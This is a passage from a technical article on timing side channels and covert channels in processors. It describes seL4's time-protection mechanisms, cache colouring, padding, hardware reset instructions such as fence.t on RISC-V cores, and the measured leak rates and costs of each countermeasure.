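| iMX.6 (Arm, 2011) | 2,100 | not tested | 12 (6.3) |
| Exynos4412 (Arm, 2012) | 2,400 | 400 (1.2) | 27 (15) |

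Both countermeasures reduced leakage on every processor, but colouring always left a detectable leak. Only instruction-based scheduling on the E6550 gave a result below its detection threshold, and that threshold is high partly because the experiment used only 600 trials per input.

Instruction-based scheduling lost the most effectiveness on newer chips, cutting the leak about 20,000-fold on the oldest chip but only 6-fold on the newest. Colouring cut the leak 200- to 1,000-fold on the three simplest chips, but only 87-fold on the Exynos and 19-fold on the E6550. A processor's complexity seems to matter more than its age, since colouring worked better on the DM3730 than on the older iMX.31.

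Instruction-based scheduling failed on the Exynos because interrupts came late, by an amount that depended on the sender's cache use. The researchers set the kernel to interrupt the receiver after 100,000 instructions. The receiver took 10 instructions to touch each cache line, so it should have touched exactly 10,000 lines each time. It touched about 12 extra lines if the sender had left the cache alone, 8 if the sender had filled the L1 cache, and about 4 if the sender had used more of the L2 cache. The processor apparently waits for a pause in the stream of instructions before it handles the interrupt, and cache misses create such pauses.

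Cache colouring on the same chip left the TLB shared. Flushing the TLB at every switch lowered the leak from 27 to 25 bits per second, still above the threshold of 13. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key would leak in a little over 40 seconds. Cock and colleagues ruled out the branch predictor but never found the cause of the remaining leak.

On the E6550, part of the leak came from the kernel. When the sender filled its half of the second-level cache, it also pushed out the kernel code that served it. The researchers confirmed this by giving the sender only a quarter of the cache, and the effect then appeared when the sender filled that quarter. Giving the kernel's stack its own colour and changing how the kernel flushed the L1 caches removed this effect, but a smaller leak remained.

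#### A small leak that wasn't small

The most worrying result came from the AM3358. With colouring, the leak was only 5 bits per second when the receiver counted cache lines, but it was 2,900 bits per second when measured with the cycle counter, which is more than with no countermeasure.

They attribute this to the sender, which could still shift the end of the receiver's turn by a few cycles, perhaps only one. Depending on where the turn ended, a loop in the receiver either finished at once or ran for another whole turn, so the small shift became a difference of about half a million cycles. A measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a better-designed receiver may extract more information from the same hardware.

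The cycle counter itself also leaked information. It seemed to miss one cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch, and every partition could read the counter. A sender could use this to transmit 1,100 bits per second. The kernel can close this channel by giving each partition its own virtual counter.

#### Leaks over a network

Cock and colleagues also tested a timing leak that needs no shared processor. Lucky Thirteen, an attack on the encryption library OpenSSL, uses small differences in how long a server takes to reject altered packets. These differences depend on the encrypted contents, so an attacker can use them to tell two encrypted packets apart.

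From a neighbouring machine, the attacker could almost always tell which of two packets the server had received. From Oregon, with the server in Sydney, the attacker could still guess correctly from a single response about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

OpenSSL's own fix tried to make every rejection take equally long, but a neighbouring attacker could still guess correctly 62% of the time. Using seL4 to hold each reply until a scheduled time lowered the figure to 57%, but didn't close the leak completely either. This method added about 10 microseconds of delay, compared with 60 for OpenSSL's fix, and required no knowledge of OpenSSL's internals.

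### Hidden state that survives every reset

If partitions take turns on a core, resetting all its hidden state at every switch could prevent timing leaks between them, but only if the manufacturer provides the necessary instructions. Intel processors had an instruction to flush all the caches, ways to flush the TLB, and a setting to turn off the data prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it, but no instruction to reset the branch predictor. Arm processors could also reset the branch predictor, but neither architecture let the kernel reset or disable the instruction prefetcher.

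Ge and colleagues' 2016 experiments show how much leaked before and after they used everything available. The table gives capacities in bits per trial for two of their processors, again with thresholds in brackets:

| Hidden state | Skylake (Intel), before | Skylake, after | Cortex-A53 (Arm), before | Cortex-A53, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 3.3 | 0.18 (0.01) | 2.8 | 0.15 (0.079) |
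| L1 instruction cache | 0.37 | 0.18 (0.09) | 4.5 | 0.5 (0.24) |
| TLB | 2.5 | 0.11 (0.06) | 3.4 | 0.14 (0.08) |
| Branch target buffer | 1.8 | 1.9 (1.2) | 1.3 | 0.15 (0.08) |
| Branch history buffer | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.002) | 1.0 | 0.5 (0.02) |

The last two rows concern parts of the branch predictor. The branch target buffer stores where jumps lead, and the branch history buffer records which way recent branches went. To test the history buffer, the sender repeatedly ran a branch, always taking it to send a 0 and never taking it to send a 1. The receiver then timed a branch at the same address in its own copy of the code. On Skylake, this typically took 32 cycles after a 0 and 42 after a 1. With every reset in use, the times were 32 and 52 cycles, so the signal was clearer. The sender had 500 turns per second, so this channel could carry about 500 bits per second.

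The leak through the instruction cache was harder to explain, since both architectures can flush that cache. The researchers suspected that Intel's processors skipped the flush because instructions rarely change. They rewrote the receiver's instructions before each flush, which forced the hardware to discard the old copies, but the leak remained. They also suspected the instruction prefetcher but couldn't check this without documentation.

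Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, reported results for three Intel processors, Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake, and for the Cortex-A53. By then the resets effectively removed the leak through the data cache on all four. Other leaks survived:

- through the instruction cache on Sandy Bridge, Haswell and the Cortex-A53;
- through the branch target buffer on Haswell and Skylake;
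- through the branch history buffer on all four.

Intel had meanwhile released new controls for the branch predictor in response to Spectre. The first version, which Intel soon withdrew, still left a leak on both Haswell and Skylake. With the later version, Ge and colleagues could no longer detect the remaining leaks, which suggests that manufacturers can fix the problem if they want to. But the kernel still had to flush all the caches at every switch. On the Sandy Bridge machine, a flush and the slower memory accesses after it took up to 12 milliseconds, while a turn in the 2016 experiments lasted 1 millisecond.

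### A new contract between hardware and software

The instruction set specifies what processor designers must implement and what programmers can rely on. A processor can follow it exactly and still leak information, as happens in Spectre attacks.

Ge and colleagues proposed adding a few guarantees to this contract:

- The operating system can either partition or reset any hidden state that partitions share.
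- If programs use a resource at the same time, the operating system can partition it, since a reset between turns wouldn't help.
- Hidden state that the processor looks up only by virtual address can be reset, and programs never use it at the same time. The operating system can't partition such state because programs choose their own virtual addresses.
- Each reset takes either a constant time or no longer than a stated maximum. Otherwise the reset could itself leak, because flushing a data cache takes longer the more modified data it holds.
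- The manufacturer states whether a reset affects state derived from data, instructions or their addresses.

Two partitions therefore shouldn't run at once on the same core, as hyperthreading would allow, because they would share its L1 caches and branch predictor. The proposal doesn't prevent timing leaks through connections such as the memory bus, because programs on different cores compete for its bandwidth and there is no stored state to reset.

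Manufacturers might object that this would reveal trade secrets or limit future designs. Ge and colleagues therefore kept the additions small and accepted that details could vary between processors, since only a small part of the operating system would depend on them.

### Reducing leaks or preventing them

In the 2013 paper on the confidentiality proof, Murray and colleagues argued that one could not fully rule out timing channels on modern commodity hardware and could at best reduce their bandwidth according to the risks of a particular system. Every countermeasure reduces performance, so they thought only someone who knew how a system would be used could decide how far to reduce the bandwidth. One countermeasure would be for the kernel to refuse system calls near the end of a partition's turn, so that none would delay the next partition.

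This view is practical because people can act on it with the processors they have. A small remaining leak may also be acceptable if there is no malicious sender. Cock and colleagues thought this might be true of customers sharing a cloud server, but they weren't certain.

A low leak rate protects only large secrets. The US Defense Department's old security criteria recommended auditing channels that leak more than 0.1 bits per second, but even at that rate, a 1,024-bit key would leak in under three hours. The AM3358 results also make it risky to rely on a measured rate, and a rate measured on one processor may not hold for another.

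Later work aims to prevent timing leaks altogether, with an operating system that provides time protection. In *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, Heiser, Murray and Klein (2020) want to remove the cause of the leaks, which is competition for limited hardware resources. They outline how one might prove that this works, assuming the hardware complies with the new contract.

Murray and Klein had both worked on the 2013 paper. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one was about commodity hardware, while the later one depends on changing the hardware. According to *Time Protection*, the Trustworthy Systems project page, complete prevention isn't possible on present hardware, and Heiser (2025), in *seL4 Research at TS@UNSW*, still lists the lack of a full reset as an open problem. Anyone running seL4 on an ordinary processor can therefore only reduce these leaks.

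## Time protection: the operating system's mechanisms and their tests

Ge and colleagues define time protection as a set of operating-system mechanisms that together keep one partition's activity from affecting how fast another runs. They built these mechanisms into an experimental version of seL4 and published their tests in 2019. Like memory protection, time protection has to work whatever the programs do. Some processors let a program reserve part of a cache for its encryption keys, but this doesn't meet that requirement, because it can protect a careful program from other programs but doesn't stop a malicious one from leaking information.

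Partitions can interfere with each other's timing only if they compete for the same hardware, so the kernel has to divide every shared resource. It can divide a resource in space, by giving each partition its own part, or in time, by resetting the resource between turns.

### Confinement and the cloud

Ge and colleagues designed time protection for two situations. The first is Lampson's confinement problem, where an untrusted program handles a secret and must not pass it on. The program might be a library, a phone app, or ordinary code that a Spectre attack has caused to leak the secret. Only one partition may run at a time here, so the system either uses a single core or gives all its cores to the same partition at once.

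The second is a cloud server, where virtual machines belonging to different customers run at the same time on different cores. A malicious program inside one of them can send the secret out over the network, so closing covert channels would achieve little. The aim is to stop side channels, through which one customer could learn another's encryption key. The protection must also add little overhead, because cloud providers make their money by keeping their hardware busy.

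Neither scenario lets two partitions share a core through hyperthreading. Both also exclude competition for the memory bus, which connects the cores to main memory. Mainstream hardware could not strictly divide the bus's bandwidth, and an Intel feature for limiting each core's share was only approximate. Under confinement, no other partition runs at the same time, so none can detect a busy bus. In the cloud, two cooperating programs could still communicate through the bus, but Ge and colleagues knew of no practical attack that used it to steal a secret from an unwitting victim.

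### Cache colouring

The large caches take too long to flush at every switch, and several cores may share them, so the kernel divides them in space. Each set in a cache holds a fixed number of lines, one in each way. The Arm test board has a 1 MiB cache with 16 ways, so consecutive addresses cover 1 MiB / 16 = 64 KiB, or 16 pages of 4 KiB, before they return to the first set. Pages 0 and 16 therefore compete for the same sets, while pages 0 and 1 use different sets.

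Pages that compete for the same sets have the same colour. For a cache of size S with w ways, and pages of size P,

number of colours = S / (w × P),

which in this example is 1 MiB / (16 × 4 KiB) = 16. If Partition 1 has only pages of colours 0 to 7 and Partition 2 only pages of colours 8 to 15, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

On seL4, the initial thread can give each partition its own colours by sorting the untyped memory by colour before handing it out. The kernel's records of a partition are stored in that partition's memory, so they automatically have the same colours.

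Colouring divides main memory along with the cache. The Arm board has 1 GiB of memory, so each colour accounts for 64 MiB, and a partition that needs a quarter of the memory also takes a quarter of the cache. Partitions can't share pages, not even a read-only copy of the same library, because earlier attacks had obtained secrets through shared code. The number of colours also limits the number of partitions. The Intel test processor has 8 colours in its second-level (L2) cache and 32 in its last-level cache, the large one that all its cores share. Typical Arm boards have only 16, according to Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*

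### Flushing the state inside a core

A 32 KiB, 8-way L1 cache has only one colour, so colouring can't divide it. It also can't divide the TLB and branch predictor, which are indexed by virtual address. The first of Ge and colleagues' five requirements is therefore that the kernel must flush all hidden state inside the core at every partition switch, unless the hardware can divide that state. This closes the prime-and-probe channels through the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictor.

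The Arm processor had instructions for all of these flushes, but the Intel processor had no usable one for the L1 caches alone. On the Intel processor, the kernel has to push out the old contents itself. It reads one word from every line of a buffer as large as the L1 data cache, then follows a chain of jumps through another buffer to replace the contents of the instruction cache.

Intel doesn't document how the cache chooses which line to evict, so this method may not replace everything in the cache. Ge and colleagues call the method brittle and potentially incomplete.

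### A separate kernel for each partition

The second requirement is that each partition has its own copy of the kernel's code and stack, and of as much of the kernel's global data as possible. Even code that never changes can leak information if partitions share it. Each system call runs a different part of the code, which brings that part into the cache and pushes out whatever else was in the same cache sets. A receiver that monitors those sets can therefore tell which calls the previous partition made.

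Ge and colleagues demonstrated a leak through a shared kernel on the Intel processor, using two partitions with separate cache colours. In each turn, the sender signalled a notification, changed a thread's priority, polled for a signal or did nothing. The receiver timed accesses to its own data in the cache sets that the kernel's code also used. Probing these sets took 500 to 700 cycles after the first two actions and 200 to 600 after the others. The receiver obtained 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. When each partition had its own kernel, the measured leak fell to 0.0006 bits, below the 0.001 bits their method can resolve. A similar leak on Arm fell from 0.02 bits to zero.

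Developers could build the copies into the system image in advance. But the number of partitions would then be fixed, and every change of policy would mean changing the kernel. Ge and colleagues instead added an operation called cloning, which copies a kernel into memory that a program supplies. The initial thread uses it as follows:

1. It sorts the free memory by colour into one pool per partition.
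2. It clones the kernel into each pool.
3. It starts a program in each pool and assigns the program's threads to the kernel there.

Cloning the kernel requires a capability, which the initial thread can withhold from all other threads. If the initial thread then destroys itself, the system stays partitioned permanently. If it keeps running, it can remove a partition's kernel and reuse the memory, as a cloud server would need to do when a customer leaves.

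All the copies occupy the same virtual addresses, so switching page tables also switches kernels, and only the stack needs a separate step. The kernel detects a partition switch by checking whether the next thread belongs to a different copy. The confidentiality theorem, however, relies on the partition scheduler, which runs partitions in fixed turns. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) returns to that scheduler to build on the existing proofs. Ge and colleagues measured a kernel that those proofs don't cover.

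Other operating systems could adopt the same approach, but less easily. Linux has its own pool of dynamically allocated memory and far more global data than seL4. Its developers would have to divide all of this or control every access to it.

#### The data that the kernels still share

Cloned kernels still share some data, about 9.5 KiB per core on the Intel machine. It includes the heads of the scheduler's queues, the interrupt tables and the pointers to the current thread. If the previous partition has pushed this data out of the cache, the kernel takes longer to return to the next partition's program.

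Third, access to the shared data must be deterministic enough not to leak information. The kernel reads every line of this data just before returning, so that all of it should be in the L1 cache whatever the previous partition did. This technique, called prefetching, proved unreliable in later work on memory shared between partitions. Ge and colleagues also checked by hand that programs on other cores couldn't learn private information from the kernel's accesses to the shared data.

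### Padding the switch

A flush can itself leak information, because it takes longer when the previous partition has modified more data. To measure this channel, Ge and colleagues wrote a receiver that constantly reads the cycle counter. A large jump in the counter shows how long the receiver was off the processor. On Arm, the sender could pass on 1.4 bits per turn by varying how much of the cache it used. On Intel, the leak was about 0.008 bits.

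The fourth requirement is to pad the flush to its worst-case time. After flushing, the kernel waits until a set time has passed since the timer interrupt, so the next partition always starts at the same point. With padding of 58.8 microseconds on Intel and 62.5 on Arm, the tests no longer detected a leak. The Arm result is weak evidence, though, because M was 0.21 bits and M0 was 0.237 for the time the receiver spent off the processor. A leak of a fifth of a bit per turn could therefore have gone unnoticed.

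The system's designer sets the padding for each partition, and the kernel uses the value for the partition it is leaving. Some switches may not need padding. For example, if a partition with public data hands over to one with secret data, a leak from the first to the second may be harmless.

#### When a system call runs past the end of a turn

A system call made just before the timer tick also delays the switch, because the kernel runs with interrupts disabled. A malicious program can control the delay by choosing a longer or shorter call. Another interrupt just before the tick has the same effect.

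Ge and colleagues solve this by making the padding long enough to cover the slowest such call or interrupt. Suppose a turn should end at 10 milliseconds and the padding is 60 microseconds. If a call overruns by 20 microseconds and the rest of the switch takes 30, the next partition starts on time at 10.06 milliseconds. If the call overruns by 40 microseconds, the next partition starts 10 microseconds late, and the delay leaks information again.

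This works only if the kernel measures the padding from a fixed time. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray specify that the next partition starts no earlier than the end of the previous turn plus the padding. If the kernel started counting when it began handling the tick, any delay before that would also delay the next partition's start.

Sethu (2025), in *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, found a related mistake in a later version of seL4 for RISC-V. The kernel read the clock while handling one timer interrupt and set the next interrupt a fixed time after that reading. The previous partition's activity affected how soon the kernel read the clock, so a sender could shift the end of the receiver's turn. The receiver could detect this shift one turn later.

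Ge and colleagues also suggest that if the tick is about to arrive, the kernel could postpone a system call until the same partition's next turn. The padding would then no longer need to cover the slowest call, but the kernel would need extra code to decide when to postpone a call. Murray and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 2013.

#### Finding the worst case

Safe padding requires an upper limit on how long the kernel can take. Measurements can't provide one, because the slowest case may never come up in a test. Ge and colleagues say the limit has to come from a worst-case execution time analysis, which calculates it from the code and a model of the processor.

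Such analyses are difficult for operating systems, which Blackham, Shi and colleagues, in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, attribute to the kernels' size, unstructured code and close ties to the hardware. They nevertheless analysed seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes the group's analysis as sound and complete and, as far as the group knows, the first for a real-time operating system with memory protection. A limit calculated for one processor doesn't carry over to another, so each new chip needs its own analysis.

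### Dividing up the interrupts

A sender can also signal through a device by starting an operation that finishes during the receiver's turn. The resulting interrupt briefly takes the processor away from the receiver.

Ge and colleagues tested this on the Intel machine with turns of 10 milliseconds. The sender set a timer with a chosen delay of 13 to 17 milliseconds, then slept. The timer interrupted the receiver 3 to 7 milliseconds into its turn, and the timing of the interrupt conveyed 0.9 bits per turn.

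Fifth, the kernel must either disable all interrupts except its own timer tick or divide them between partitions. In the experimental version, each interrupt belongs to one copy of the kernel, and the processor ignores it while another copy is running. With interrupts divided this way, M fell to 0.0005 bits, below the M0 of 0.0007. A simpler test in Ge and colleagues' 2018 preprint had shown the same effect on Intel and Arm processors.

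Drivers can therefore use interrupts, which the confidentiality theorem doesn't allow. But the kernel doesn't require designers to divide the interrupts. They may assign one interrupt to several partitions and accept the leak.

Leaving out some details for multicore systems, a complete partition switch goes like this:

1. The kernel handles the timer tick.
2. It blocks all interrupts.
3. It switches to the next partition's stack, thread and kernel copy.
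4. It unblocks the next partition's interrupts.
5. It flushes the hidden state inside the core.
6. It reads all the shared kernel data into the cache.
7. It waits for the padding time to run out.
8. It sets the timer for the next tick and returns to the program.

The kernel has to read the shared data after flushing, because the flush would otherwise throw that data out again. It also has to finish reading before the wait ends, because the reading time depends on whether the data is still in one of the larger caches.

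### What still leaked

The table shows the leakage between partitions that take turns on one core, in thousandths of a bit per trial, with M0 in brackets. The Intel processor is a Haswell and the Arm processor is a Cortex-A9. The Arm figures for the L2 cache come from the preprint.

| Hidden state | Haswell, before | Haswell, after | Cortex-A9, before | Cortex-A9, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
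| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Only the L2 cache on the Haswell still had a clear leak. The result for its L1 instruction cache also exceeds M0 but is too small for the method to resolve. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the L2 leak from 50.5 to 6.4, with an M0 of 4.1. The prefetcher apparently keeps a record of recent memory accesses that no available reset clears, so it can leak even if the two partitions' data never occupies the same part of the cache. Ge and colleagues suspected that the remaining leak came from the instruction prefetcher. Flushing every cache and disabling the data prefetcher closed the channel, but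 with much higher overhead.

Some thresholds in the Arm column are high, which makes its cleaner results less certain. The branch target buffer leaked only 7.5 before protection, so a test with a threshold of 73.5 can't show whether that changed. The Cortex-A9 was also already dated, and the team hadn't yet adapted its kernel to newer Arm processors. Ge (2019) concluded in *Principled Elimination of Microarchitectural Timing Channels through Operating-System Enforced Time Protection* that every processor examined, Intel or Arm, had some channel that an operating system couldn't close.

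For the cloud scenario, Ge and colleagues repeated a known attack on the encryption program GnuPG. The victim repeatedly decrypted a file on one core while a spy on another core monitored the last-level cache. The spy could detect each squaring operation from activity in one cache set, and the gaps between squarings revealed the key, with long gaps for ones and short gaps for zeros. After colouring, the spy could no longer see any of the victim's cache activity.

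Sethu later found two more leaks in tests on a RISC-V board whose processor has a special reset instruction. One came from the display controller, which constantly reads the picture from memory. When the sender made many memory requests, the controller's requests piled up and slowed the receiver's reads. Colouring didn't help, and only turning the controller off removed the leak. So the memory bus can carry information even if just one partition runs at a time, when a device is also using the bus.

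The other leak was tiny, at 0.0019 bits against an M0 of 0.0007. Sethu traced it to the scheduler's queues, although each kernel in this version should have had its own copy in its own colours. Reading the queues in advance reduced the leak, but Sethu suspected a deeper cause and didn't find it.

### What time protection costs

An obvious objection is that all this flushing, waiting and dividing must make a computer much slower. The direct cost of a switch did rise sharply, though from a very low level. These are the times in microseconds without padding:

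| | Haswell | Cortex-A9 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.2–0.5 | 0.7–1.6 |
| Time protection | 30 | 27–31 |
| Flushing every cache | 271 | 414 |

Time protection takes about 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, compared with 3–4% for flushing everything. The improvised flush of the instruction cache takes up most of the Haswell's 30 microseconds. Ge and colleagues estimated that proper flush instructions would cut the L1 flush to well under 1 microsecond.

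Cloning a kernel took 79 microseconds on the Haswell and 608 on the Cortex-A9, while starting a process in Linux took 257 and 4,300 respectively. Each copy needs roughly 100 KiB of memory per core. Support for cloning barely affected the speed of messages between programs on the Haswell, but made them about 14% slower on the Cortex-A9. All address spaces can share a single kernel's TLB entries, but separate kernels need separate entries, which often displace one another in the Cortex-A9's TLB.

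The team measured the slowdown of whole programs with Splash-2, an old set of scientific benchmarks. Each program had half the cache and alternated with an idle partition. Including padding, the average slowdown was 3.4% on the Haswell and 1.1% on the Cortex-A9, with worst cases of 11.1% and 7.1%. Padding accounted for only 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points of the averages.

On Arm, the program that slowed most was a ray tracer that uses a lot of cache. It ran 6.5% slower with half the cache and 2.5% slower with three quarters of it. In the preprint's test, where the other partition constantly probed the caches, the same program ran 2% faster with time protection than without, because the other partition could no longer evict its cached data.

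These results address much of the objection for programs that mostly compute and have turns of 10 milliseconds. Padding would take up a larger share of shorter turns, since 58.8 microseconds is 0.6% of a 10-millisecond turn but 6% of a 1-millisecond one. Heiser points out that the tests also omit the performance loss from giving up large pages. A large page spans many ordinary ones and so contains many colours. Coloured partitions therefore have to use small pages, and the TLB then covers less memory.

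The benchmarks don't measure the largest performance loss, which comes from idle cores. Both test machines have four cores, but under confinement only one partition may run at a time, so a single-threaded program leaves three cores idle. A cloud server can keep every core busy and may not need padding, but there time protection guards only against side channels.

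## Processor instructions that clear hidden state

The contract that Ge and colleagues proposed requires processors to let the operating system partition or reset all shared hidden state, and it limits how long a reset can take. Existing processors have no complete reset for the state inside a core, so the kernel has to improvise one by filling the caches with its own data.

Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, measured how well this works on CVA6, a processor core from ETH Zurich. CVA6 has a public design and implements RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use and extend. It executes instructions in program order, which makes it much simpler than a desktop processor, but it can run a full operating system. The team ran an experimental, unverified version of seL4 on it and coloured the second-level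 cache, so that any leak had to come from inside the core.

Without protection, the L1 data cache leaked 1.6 bits per trial. With turns of 1 millisecond, a sender could transmit a 256-bit encryption key in less than a third of a second. The improvised flush lowered the leak only to 1.2 bits. CVA6 picks the cache line to replace pseudo-randomly, so reading a cache-sized buffer doesn't reliably push out all the old contents. Reading the buffer again removes more, but the time needed rises quickly. In slides for an earlier paper, Wistoff (2021) reported that a switch took about 12,000 cycles with a single software flush of the data cache and 52,000 with a double one, compared with 1,500 for a hardware flush.

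### Clearing everything by default

The hardware flush was an early form of fence.t, short for "temporal fence". Wistoff and colleagues had proposed the instruction in *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020). They credit the idea of such a fence to a mailing-list post by Krste Asanović, one of RISC-V's creators. The kernel executes fence.t when it switches partitions. The instruction changes nothing that the instruction set defines, except that it advances the cycle and instruction counters.

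Deciding what to clear is difficult. A basic flush of the L1 caches, TLBs and branch predictors reduced the leak through the data cache to 10.7 thousandths of a bit, still above the limit of what chance could explain (M0), which was 1.6 thousandths. The timing of memory accesses also depended on small components in the core, including the shift register that generates pseudo-random numbers for replacing cache lines and the arbiters that decide which unit may use the cache next.

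The team then also cleared these components, but in one configuration the measured leak rose to 0.248 bits. Simulations showed that the flush signal could reach components in different clock cycles, so one that still held old state could pass it to one that was already clean. A memory request issued just before fence.t could also remain pending until the flush was over. The core then discarded the response, but handling it left a trace. Wistoff and colleagues think such small leaks became more visible because the larger flush had removed other sources of noise.

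Their final version, called microreset, doesn't depend on a list of what to clear. It clears every flip-flop in the core, the circuits that each store one bit, unless the designers have explicitly excluded it. On CVA6 they excluded the integer and floating-point registers, the control registers, and the controller that runs the reset. The instruction works in six steps:

1. Save the address of the next instruction.
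2. Write modified data in the L1 cache back to the next level of memory.
3. Wait for outstanding memory requests to finish, and accept no new ones.
4. Overwrite, line by line, any storage that has no reset signal, such as the cache arrays.
5. Clear all the other flip-flops, holding the signal for 16 cycles so that it reaches the whole core.
6. Continue from the saved address.

If a designer leaves a register off the list of exclusions, the register loses its contents at every switch, so programs fail and ordinary testing is likely to reveal the mistake. A component left off a list of things to flush would instead leak information without causing a visible failure. But the kernel still has to save and restore the excluded registers itself, and could mishandle one, as happened with PAR_EL1.

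The table shows the leaks in thousandths of a bit per trial, with M0 in brackets. The team built CVA6 with two kinds of data cache. A write-through cache passes each change on immediately, while a write-back cache keeps changes until it needs the space.

| Hidden state | Write-through, before | Write-through, after microreset | Write-back, before | Write-back, after microreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
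| L1 data cache | 1,629 | 21.9 (27.8) | 1,620 | 32.6 (37.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 1,891 | 42.0 (42.5) | 1,893 | 13.5 (13.4) |
| TLB for data | 378 | 4.3 (7.9) | 363 | 60.9 (91.6) |
| Branch target buffer | 3,611 | 137.6 (161.7) | 3,690 | 83.1 (162.7) |
| Branch history table | 3,933 | 0.0 (0.0) | 4,147 | 0.0 (0.0) |

One result, for the instruction cache in the write-back version, is 0.1 above its threshold. With ten tests at 95% confidence, that could easily be chance. The branch target buffer's thresholds are around 160, so it could still leak a tenth of a bit per trial without the test detecting it.

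### The time a reset takes

Clearing the core made another leak much worse at first. When the receiver measured how long it had been off the processor, it obtained 1.3 bits per trial without a reset and 7.3 with fence.t, out of a possible 8. The sender could set the length of the switch by choosing how many cache lines to modify.

Wistoff and colleagues therefore moved the padding into the processor. The kernel stores a number of cycles in a new control register, and fence.t doesn't finish until that many cycles have passed since the timer interrupt. With a cache full of modified data, a switch took 21,755 cycles:

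| Part of the switch | Cycles |
|---|---|
| From the timer interrupt to the start of fence.t | 3,077 |
| Writing back and emptying the data cache | 18,646 |
| Waiting for outstanding memory requests | 16 |
| Clearing the flip-flops | 16 |

With 22,000 cycles of padding, the leak fell to 1.4 thousandths of a bit, below the M0 of 1.6. This padding is also based on measurement, not worst-case analysis.

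Clearing the whole core takes hardly any longer than flushing the data cache. The core resets most components in parallel, so clearing more of them usually adds no time. After a demanding program, a switch with fence.t took less than 21,000 cycles longer than an unprotected one. That is 0.2% of the time on a 1 GHz processor that switches 100 times a second. In the 2022 preprint, Wistoff and colleagues had assumed 1,000 switches a second, which gives about 2%. The Splash-2 benchmarks ran 0.7% slower on average. The changes made the core about 0.4% larger, and the fence.t controller accounts for roughly a third of that increase.

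### Cores that execute instructions out of order

Faster processors execute instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, regardless of program order. These processors have far more hidden state, and it is harder to separate from the state that programs need. Some designs keep a program's current register values in the same register file as results that the processor may later discard. Clearing the whole file would destroy the program's data, but leaving it all uncleared could leak information.

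Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) designed a variant for these cores, fence.t.s, which leaves part of the clearing to software and reuses mechanisms already in the core. They tried it on OpenC910, the public version of a commercial core from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. They reported full protection against timing channels inside the core, with negligible extra hardware and a 1.0% slowdown. OpenC910 is a more relevant test than CVA6 for fast processors, but the researchers added the protection themselves, and T-Head's chips don't have it.

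### Searching a design for leaks

Prime-and-probe tests find only the leaks that testers think to provoke. *AutoCC* (Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for leaks in a circuit's source code, which describes how the circuit's registers change in each clock cycle.

The method makes two copies of the circuit. Before the switch, the copies may receive different inputs, which represent a program that holds different secrets. After the switch, both receive the same inputs. A formal verification tool then looks for any sequence of events in which their outputs differ. If it finds one, it shows the sequence cycle by cycle, so the designers can see where the information was stored and how it leaked. Nonleakage compares two runs in the same way, but here a result that arrives one cycle later counts as a difference, so the comparison covers timing.

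Some of the differences the tool reports are harmless. On Vscale, a small RISC-V core, it initially flagged that the two copies had different values in the program's registers. An operating system would have replaced these values at the switch, so the researchers added a condition that they be equal. A condition that assumes too much would hide a real leak, so someone still has to judge what the kernel will handle.

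Orenes-Vera and colleagues examined two RISC-V cores and two accelerators, and found both known and new channels, as well as some ordinary hardware bugs. The tool's instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, describe a case in CVA6. In less than 30 minutes, the search produced a 76-cycle sequence in which old data already marked invalid in the instruction cache influenced the address of the next instruction. A flush that only marks entries as invalid can therefore leave data that affects later execution. For an AES encryption accelerator, the tool could prove in under six hours that no leaking sequence exists under the conditions the researchers had set.

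### Assigning hardware to partitions

In 2021, Escouteloup, Lashermes and colleagues instead proposed an instruction set extension that lets software allocate hardware resources to security domains. A processor could do this by tagging each cache or branch predictor entry with the number of the domain that owns it.

The advantage is that a partition can keep its state while others run, so it doesn't start each turn with empty caches, and the core doesn't have to write back modified data at every switch. In principle, two partitions could run on the same core at once, which a reset between turns can't make safe.

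Tags alone aren't enough, because they stop a partition from using another's entries but not from pushing those entries out, which can slow the other partition down. The hardware also has to reserve space for each partition, and the structures inside a core are small. Wistoff and colleagues argue that designers size these structures for a single program to use fully, so dividing them usually reduces performance too much. They also argue that earlier designs, including this one, start by identifying the vulnerable components, so any arbiter the designers overlook remains shared.

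Fence.t seems the better choice for a system with turns of 10 milliseconds, where a reset adds little overhead. Tagging becomes more attractive if partitions switch very often or have to share a core. The published tests don't settle which is better, because Escouteloup and colleagues ran theirs without an operating system, on an embedded core built to model known vulnerabilities.

### A standard instruction and a proof

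Processor makers are more likely to add such an instruction if it becomes part of the RISC-V standard. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, has a task group for this purpose. *Timing Fences Home*, the group's page, lists Lashermes as acting chair and Wistoff as vice-chair. According to the *Timing Fences Task Group TG Charter*, the group is to produce a small extension (perhaps one or two instructions), a prototype core, a formal model and a set of tests for common covert channels.

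The *2025-01-28 Official Meeting Notes* (2025) record that the members approved the charter by six votes to one, with one abstention, after discussing why alternatives to timing fences were out of scope. The *2025-02-04 Security HC Official Meeting Notes* (2025), from a meeting of the organisation's security committee a week later, describe the temporal fence as "difficult to test and certify" but accept it as a requirement.

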